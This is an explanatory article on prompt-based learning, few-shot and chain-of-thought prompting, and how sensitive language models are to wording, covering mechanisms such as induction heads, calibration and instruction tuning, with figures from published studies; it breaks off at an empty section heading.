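# Prompt-based learning and chain-of-thought prompting in large language models, and their sensitivity to wording

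## What a prompt is and how it steers a language model

A large language model is a computer program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts existing writing well. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives to the trained model, which then continues or answers it. In prompt-based learning, the prompt alone sets the task by describing it, showing solved examples, or both, and the weights do not change. Chain-of-thought prompting, a form of prompt-based learning that dates from 2022, gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer.

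Prompting lets one model do many tasks, but it also makes the result depend on how the request is worded. Two prompts that any reader would take for the same question can produce different answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and its size is hard to judge without knowing what happens between the prompt and the answer.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. The model may receive different numbers for "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front, so a stray space that no human reader would notice can change the input.

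At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before: P(next token | text so far). The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, set out for OpenAI's model GPT-2:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

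To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If one token is three times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5 and about 1.7 times as likely at 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

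A model at temperature zero should in theory give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that it may not do so in practice, because chips that process batches of requests in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently.

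### A film review as a prediction problem

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the next review is "The jokes are old, but I laughed all the way home." The older way to automate this was to collect thousands of labelled reviews and train a model on them. Prompting turns the task into one a language model can already do: predicting the next word.

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure with a template, a fixed wording with two slots: "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." The software replaces [X] with the review and leaves [Z] open. Someone chooses beforehand which words may fill [Z] and which label each word stands for. Here "good" means positive and "bad" means negative, though several words can share a label. The model then assigns a probability to each completed sentence, and the label of the more probable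 one is the prediction.

Suppose that after "Overall, it was a" the model gives a probability of 6% to "good" and 2% to "bad", with the other 92% spread over "fun", "long", "great" and the rest of the vocabulary. The text before the slot is the same in both sentences, so its probability cancels out, and "movie" is about equally likely after either word. With only "good" and "bad" permitted as answers, "good" therefore has a probability of 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, and the review counts as positive.

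The comparison favors words that are common whatever comes before them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) corrected for this on three test sets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They divided each candidate's probability by its probability after a bare cue such as "Answer:". If "good" followed the bare cue 3% of the time and "bad" 1%, both ratios in the example would be 2, and the apparent preference for "good" would not come from the review. The same model outputs can therefore yield a firm prediction or a tie, depending on the scoring rule.

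The person writing the prompt also chooses the template. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) classify sentiment with a prompt of the form "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The task is the same, but the model is computing the probabilities of different words after a different text, so the result won't necessarily be 75% again.

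With current chat models, evaluators mostly let the model write its answer in full and use a second program to extract the label from the text. This adds another source of error, since the program may miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

The table shows the review in four prompts. A demonstration is a solved example inside a prompt. Zero-shot prompts contain no demonstrations, and few-shot prompts contain a handful.

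| Kind of prompt | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Is this film review positive or negative? "The jokes are old, but I laughed all the way home." |
| Few-shot | "Two hours I will never get back." → negative. "The whole family cried and clapped." → positive. "The jokes are old, but I laughed all the way home." → |
| Chain of thought, with a demonstration | "Two hours I will never get back." The writer regrets the time spent. → negative. "The jokes are old, but I laughed all the way home." |
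| Chain of thought, zero-shot | Is this film review positive or negative? "The jokes are old, but I laughed all the way home." Let's think step by step. |

A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes both forms of chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt can include demonstrations that go from question through intermediate steps to answer, or only the phrase "Let's think step by step". In either case, the model might write that the complaint about the jokes is mild, that laughing all the way home suggests enjoyment, and that the review is positive. These sentences become part of the text so far, so the probabilities for the final label depend on them.

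### How prompting replaced retraining for many tasks

Fine-tuning, the alternative to prompting, continues a model's training on examples of one task and makes lasting changes to its weights. A prompt changes only the model's input, so its effect ends with that input. Brown and colleagues use the term in-context learning for the way a model adapts to a task from its prompt. They report that fine-tuning typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, whereas their few-shot prompts held between 10 and 100, about as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once.

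GPT-2 gave an early sign that this could work. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Radford and colleagues reasoned that such text contains many incidental examples of tasks, such as sentences that quote some French and then translate it, and that a model good at predicting the text would have to learn the tasks too. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") at the end. Without it, GPT-2's summaries scored 6.4 points lower on a measure of overlap with human-written ones. For translation, they filled the prompt with pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign.

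The results were poor. Even with the hint, the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and the translations into French were slightly worse than those made by replacing each word using a dictionary.

GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, did much better. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. A fine-tuned model that also had no documents to consult got 60.5%. Fine-tuning still did better on some other tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score from 14.6% to 29.9%, but the fine-tuned model reached 36.6%.

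One GPT-3 result shows that demonstrations can convey the form of the expected answer as well as knowledge. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and GPT-2's errors were mostly words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages with a blank at the end and included solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 86.4%, from 76.2% with the ordinary layout and no demonstrations. With only one demonstration, the new layout scored 72.5%, lower than the ordinary layout with none. GPT-3 apparently needed several examples to recognize the pattern of a single missing word.

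In 2021, Liu and colleagues surveyed this work and named it "prompt-based learning". In their account, the effort in language processing had moved from designing features of the data to designing network architectures, then training objectives, and now prompts. They also noted a drawback, which is that somebody has to find a prompt that works.

Instruction tuning is one of two later developments in training that changed what a prompt has to contain. It trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model follows descriptions of tasks. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe the result as a move from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want".

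Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach a good result), to produce a chain of thought without being asked. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, let users directly set the amount of reasoning, which users previously controlled through the wording of the prompt.

### Four test sets

Much of the evidence on prompting comes from a few collections of questions with known answers.

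GSM8K contains about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each of which takes a few steps to solve and has a number as its answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA is much smaller, with 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard even for skilled non-specialists with web access. Many evaluations use only a 198-question subset called Diamond. MedQA draws on medical licensing exams. Most studies use its English part, which follows the United States exam and typically describes a patient and offers several diagnoses or treatments.

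Scores are less precise when the question set is small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the term "data noise" for the variation in scores that comes from which questions happen to be in the set. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 2.4 on all 448. Comparing two prompts question by question on the same set removes much of this noise, but a gap of a point or two on GPQA is still weak evidence that one prompt is better.

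### Rewording, changing the task, and chance

A model's answer about the film review can change for three reasons. The first is a meaning-preserving change to the prompt, such as replacing "Overall, it was a" with "All in all, it was a", which leaves the correct answer the same. The second is a new task with its own correct answer, such as asking whether the reviewer would recommend the film to children. The third is sampling noise, where a second run of the same prompt gives a different answer because the software drew a different token. Prompt sensitivity refers only to the effect of rewording, so a study of it has to exclude the other two effects.

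*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a strict rule for separating a rewording from a change of task. Variants of a prompt must share the task, the inserted question, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. By that rule, adding "Let's think step by step" to the review prompt is more than a rewording because it changes how much the model reasons, even though the review stays just as positive. Asking for one to five stars instead of a word is also more than a rewording because it changes the answer format.

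Sampling noise is easy to overlook and can be mistaken for an effect of wording. If a model answers "positive" 75% of the time and "negative" 25% of the time under each of two wordings, a single run of each will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. A researcher who counts changed answers will then report a large effect of wording where there is none. Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness, but it makes changed answers a poor measure of how much the probabilities shifted. A drop in the probability of "positive" from 51% to 49% always changes the answer, while a drop from 95% to 55% never does.

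The remedy is to run each prompt several times and divide up the variance. If A is the model's score on question x in one random run ε, Wang's basic split is

Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A])

where Varₓ(E_ε[A]) reflects how much questions differ in difficulty and Eₓ(Var_ε[A]) how much answers to one question vary from run to run. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a term for differences between wordings of the same question. But its experiments ran each wording only once, so chance variation ends up inside the wording term, and the paper accordingly treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

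The effect of wording varies widely. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. Answers to the positive and negative questions pointed to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, while two answers to the identical positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. The phrasing therefore accounted for a statistically significant difference of about four percentage points, but most of the disagreement would have occurred without the change in phrasing.

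*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that when models score a robot's progress from images, their scores vary more across paraphrases of an instruction than across repeated calls with the same instruction. The average standard deviation was 0.52 across paraphrases and 0.09 across ten repeated calls.

Even within one experiment, the relative effects of the prompt and of variation between repeated runs can depend on what is measured. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs explained about 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. Five of the ten prompts added something substantial, such as an example or a creative persona, and only four made minor edits to the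 basic request, so the 36% does not measure sensitivity to rewording.

A model's sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for gender bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased a single sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The first figure would usually be taken as evidence of gender bias, but the difference between the two is too small to tell from chance.

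## Steering with examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt is a list of solved cases that ends with an unsolved one. To build one for film reviews, someone picks a few reviews with known labels and writes each into the same template, such as "Review: … Sentiment: positive". Software joins these demonstrations in some order, with a line break or other separator between them, then adds the new review in the same template and stops after "Sentiment:". With k demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) and a new input x, the prediction is the label y with the highest

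P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

Whoever writes the prompt has to choose the examples, their number and their order, and these choices can matter as much as the template.

### What GPT-3 gained from examples

Demonstrations helped GPT-3 much more on some tasks than on others. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Brown and colleagues (2020) measured accuracies of 14.4% with no demonstrations, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. They also asked GPT-3 to recover words that had a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, such as "succession" written as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Accuracy rose from 8.3% with no demonstrations to 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100.

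Examples helped little on other tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, they raised GPT-3's accuracy from 78.9% to 79.3%. The model restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, with or without examples.

The two large gains probably have different causes. Demonstrations rarely contain the answer to the next factual question, so GPT-3 must already have stored most of the facts in its weights, and the examples made it more likely to produce them in the expected form. The symbol puzzle is so artificial that the training text probably contained little like it. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appeared to learn this task from the prompt, though they could not rule out that the task was in the training data.

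### Working out which task the text belongs to

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced the effect of demonstrations to something every language model has to do in training. To predict the next sentence of a document, a model must work out what kind of document it is. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call a hidden regularity of this kind a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account it does so because it infers that the lines share a concept, a name followed by a nationality. They write the prediction as

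p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each possible concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. Demonstrations work by changing these probabilities.

Suppose there are only two possible concepts, nationality and occupation, and they start out equally likely. If "German" follows "Albert Einstein was" 40% of the time in texts about nationality and 2% of the time in texts about occupation, the first example makes nationality 20 times as likely as occupation. A second example with the same ratio makes it 400 times as likely, a probability of 99.75%. If "Polish" follows "Marie Curie was" 50% of the time under nationality and 1% under occupation, its average probability, weighted by how likely each concept is, rises from 25.5% without examples to 49.9% with two.

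In general, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one shrinks as exp(n · r), where n is the number of examples. Here r is the average, per example, of the log ratio of the text's probability under θ to its probability under the right concept. In the example r is ln(1/20), or about −3, so a few demonstrations are enough.

Unlike a real biography, however, a prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps make the text improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. They also proved that longer examples reduce the error, so the inputs, and not only the labels, help identify the task.

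The proof makes two simplifying assumptions, that documents come from hidden Markov models (processes that move step by step between unseen states, each of which emits words) and that the language model has matched its training data perfectly. Real models do not seem to follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the examples carries no information. For example, a Bayesian predictor might give "positive" a probability of 70%. If it then draws an extra example from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt, its probability for the next case must still be 70% on average. A model that fails this test may still use the examples to narrow down the task.

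### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

Xie and colleagues' formula describes a calculation but not where in the network it happens. Other researchers have looked for it in the attention heads. These are the parts of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model can have hundreds of them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the preceding token to each token. The second, the induction head, attends to earlier tokens whose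 record matches the current token and raises their probability of coming next. After the final "Sentiment:" in a few-shot prompt, such a head would raise the probability of the labels that followed earlier occurrences of "Sentiment:".

Literal copying doesn't determine which of those labels suits the new review. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that large models contain a looser form of copying that matches similar passages as well as identical ones.

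Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models at many stages of training. Early in training, induction heads formed as the models became much better at using context. When the researchers altered the network so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement came at that point too. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the models' ability to use context. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from solving a task from examples.

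Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues have since worked out how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). Training moves the weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, three of which account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. They gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, prompts with demonstrations of simple tasks such as naming antonyms or capital cities, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, which made the model worse at the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. If this raised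 the probability of the right answer, the head evidently carried information about the task. They call the sum of the average outputs of the ten most effective heads, out of 448, a function vector.

Adding this vector partway through the network made GPT-J do the task without demonstrations. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only inputs that the model got right with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

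In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads by disabling heads of each kind in 12 models with up to seven billion weights and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Heads that score high on the measure for one kind tend to score fairly high on the other, so disabling induction heads can remove function-vector heads by accident. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

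Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models when measured as Olsson and colleagues did, by the gap in loss between early and late tokens. Much of the apparent conflict between the two theories therefore came from measuring different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but they found none that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism.

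Two other papers complicate this result. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences, while switching off equally many other heads had little effect. That control does not rule out that some of the disabled induction heads also carried function vectors. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which are separate from ordinary induction heads and continue patterns of abstract variables instead of literal tokens. Their output resembles function vectors. If that is right, a kind of pattern continuation may produce function vectors.

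### Recognizing a task or learning one

If demonstrations mainly identify a task that the model can already do, wrong labels should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets with six models, the largest being GPT-3. They used 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the permitted labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and by no more than five points overall.

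Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. In these experiments, the demonstrations helped mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out.

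Still, random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels. When a task has two possible labels, about half of the randomly assigned ones are correct, so the prompt contains no consistent pattern that contradicts what the model already knows.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the prompt's demonstrations, with 16 demonstrations per label, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its accuracy, while one that followed it perfectly would fall from, say, 80% to 20%. Small models hardly changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the reversed rule. When the researchers instead replaced "negative" and "positive" with the uninformative labels "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy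 than large ones.

Jerry Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, but size can't be the whole explanation. They grouped GPT-3 with the small models because it fell only to about chance, even though it has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Training also mattered. With all labels reversed, Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning, never fell clearly below chance. Yet instruction tuning improved results with "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest PaLM model. It apparently helped the models learn new pairings but made it harder for them to override the familiar meanings of words.

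Open models are also sensitive to the labels in a prompt's examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversing these labels usually made the predictions of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

The two sets of results are compatible if the model combines prior knowledge with evidence from the prompt, as in Xie and colleagues' formula. Random labels do not favor any alternative rule, so the model relies on the ordinary meaning of "positive". Thirty-two consistently reversed labels are strong evidence for a different rule, which some models can follow. Recognizing a task and learning a new one would then be a matter of degree, and the balance between them depends on the model, the labels and the number of demonstrations.

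A prompt writer who relies on Min and colleagues' result might tolerate careless labels, but a model that learns from the labels could pick up a systematic mistake. Reasoning models may also be vulnerable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 follows the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training, though that test did not use reversed labels.

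### Choosing examples that resemble the question

Even correct examples differ in how much they help. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) classified film reviews using five randomly chosen sets of examples. Four sets gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%.

Examples can also be chosen separately for each question. In one study, a smaller language model turned every sentence into a list of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar lists, and software used these lists to pick the solved examples closest to the new question. On 100 items from Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest examples and 31% with the ten most distant. That sample is too small to measure the gap precisely, but similar examples also did better on the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set, where they gave 92.0% accuracy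 and random examples averaged 88.0%.

To test whether GPT-3 simply copies the labels of the nearest examples, Liu, Shen and colleagues let those examples vote on the label without GPT-3. The vote was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, so GPT-3 was contributing something the labels alone did not contain. However, when they selected the examples using a sentence model already trained on sentiment, the vote alone reached 92.5% and GPT-3 reached 93.4% with the same kind of selection, so the choice of examples accounted for nearly all of the accuracy.

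Min and colleagues' experiment with unrelated sentences suggests that examples from the same domain help because they make the prompt look more like ordinary text on one subject, which is what the model learned to continue. Similar examples can also show which details an answer should include. When Liu, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to describe tables of sports statistics, similar examples led it to report points, rebounds and assists, whereas with random ones it sometimes added facts that were not in the table. Researchers later selected examples by similarity for medical exam questions and included reasoning in them.

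### Order and three biases

The same examples can work well in one order and fail in another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave an accuracy of over 85% and others about 50%, which is no better than chance.

No order was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next largest, and the rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of just 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. For film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 for the one with 175 billion. For classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the largest model still had a standard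 deviation of 7.3 points.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found a similar range of accuracies, from 54.3% to 93.4%, and traced much of it to three biases. GPT-3 favored the most frequent label in the prompt (majority-label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and words common in its training text (common-token bias).

The last example's label could influence the model more than the most frequent label. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, the smaller GPT-3 model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Majority-label bias can make one example worse than none, because the model tends to repeat that example's label. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9% when Zhao and colleagues added a single example. On the same test, GPT-3 predicted the topic "book" 11 times as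 often as "artist", although both were equally frequent in the data. This fits the common-token bias, since topics with more common names tended to get more predictions.

Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations raised accuracy but that the differences between orders remained large. Order may matter less in models that can process much longer prompts. According to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Bertsch and colleagues found in 2024 that it mattered much less with hundreds of examples. Su and colleagues found that changing the single character that separates examples could shift MMLU scores by 18 to 29 points.

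Lu and colleagues also devised a way to choose an order without extra labelled data. They had the model write new, unlabelled inputs, classified these under each order, and picked orders whose predictions were spread evenly over the labels. For the largest GPT-2 model, this raised the average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. No reliable general rule has emerged since, and *Order Matters* (2025) stresses how hard it is to find an order that works everywhere.

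### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates a prompt's bias and divides it out. To estimate the bias, they keep the demonstrations but replace the new review with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased prompt should give each label the same probability, but GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% after one negative and then one positive demonstration.

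Suppose the empty input gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, and that a real review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Without calibration, the prediction is positive. Dividing each probability for the review by the one for the empty input gives

positive: 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86
negative: 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

These numbers sum to about 2.19. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative", so the prediction flips to "negative". The review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review, which counts as evidence against "positive" after calibration.

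With two labels, the procedure amounts to moving the threshold. In this example, a review needs a probability above 0.7, rather than 0.5, to count as positive. Zhao and colleagues describe a real prompt that produced many false positives. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. Across tasks, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. The researchers averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs, because "N/A" is itself text that might favor one label.

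The division is similar to the correction Brown and colleagues made with a bare "Answer:", but here the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the estimate includes the effects of their labels and order.

Lu and colleagues confirmed that most failing orders of examples produce lopsided predictions. Calibration improved accuracy a great deal, but large differences between orders remained. Moving a threshold helps only if the model gives the positive label a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones, and some orders may weaken that difference. Calibration also needs the probabilities of the labels, so it doesn't apply directly to a chat model that writes an explanation before its answer.

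### Whether examples still help

Instruction-tuned models can follow a description of the task, so they have less need for examples to show what the task is. The gains from examples now vary widely between models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences such as "birds fly, so this bird probably flies". Examples improved the score of Claude 3 Haiku by 25.1 points and that of an early version of GPT-4o by 16.3. Models that already did well hardly changed, except for Claude 3 Opus, which lost 6.8 points. In *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025), the scores of most models levelled off as the number of examples grew, but those of two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, dropped sharply after the first example.

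*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model, states that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance. The blogger tnn1t1s, in *Few-Shot Prompting*, singled out this finding as a challenge to conventional wisdom. A press summary by Nature Asia also lists sensitivity to prompts among R1's limitations.

*Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under realistic rules and deliberately strange ones, supports the warning. A later version of R1, from May 2025, scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, also fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while the 72-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 stayed nearly perfect. Because R1 was already at 100%, the test could not have shown that examples help it.

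*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that an example helped on harder problems, taken from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. Three smaller versions of R1, with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion weights, were most accurate with one solved example that included its reasoning. Further examples rarely helped and often lowered accuracy. The 32-billion-weight model had a reported gain of 467% over a direct prompt, which means its accuracy with the direct prompt was at most 18%. Part of the gain may come from replacing a prompt that suited the model badly, so it does not show that an example would add much to a good zero-shot prompt.

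## Steering with a description of the task

A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving worked examples, such as "Is this film review positive or negative?" followed by the review. Chat models now handle such prompts easily, but GPT-3 often did not. A model trained only to continue web pages might respond with another question, as if the first were part of a quiz. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

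Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suggested a related reason for GPT-3's weak zero-shot results on tasks such as reading comprehension: without examples, a prompt may not resemble anything in the training text. "TL;DR:" presumably helped GPT-2 summarize because people online write it before summaries, whereas few web pages contain a formal instruction followed by its result.

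### Training on instructions

Instruction tuning trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. To build a model called FLAN, Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets, sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Most templates described the original task in different words, but up to three per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. They put each training example into a randomly chosen template and trained a 137-billion-weight model further on the results. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers in the prompt, because a model may otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

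"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for new kinds of task by leaving a whole cluster of datasets out of training at a time. The version tested on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was trained without any inference datasets. It was also trained without paraphrasing datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

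Without examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten it did so even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the template that did best on separate development data, so a user's first attempt at an instruction might do worse. Instruction tuning also improved on the original 137-billion-weight model for most datasets, but it helped on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

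To test whether the gains came from the instructions or just from practice on many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained one version on bare inputs and outputs and another with only the dataset's name before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new tasks. Instruction tuning made models with eight billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. Within two years, however, an instruction-tuned model with only three billion weights, Flan-T5-XL, outperformed GPT-3 on some tests.

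Academic datasets cover only a small part of what people ask for. In a sample of prompts that customers sent to OpenAI, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore built InstructGPT mainly from customers' prompts. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by a team of 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the contractors' preferences. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to adjust InstructGPT's weights so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

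Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN datasets. Against a common baseline, that model won 29.8% of comparisons and InstructGPT won 73.4%. These contractors came from the group whose preferences were used to train InstructGPT, but contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in an instruction.

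### Whether models use the meaning of an instruction

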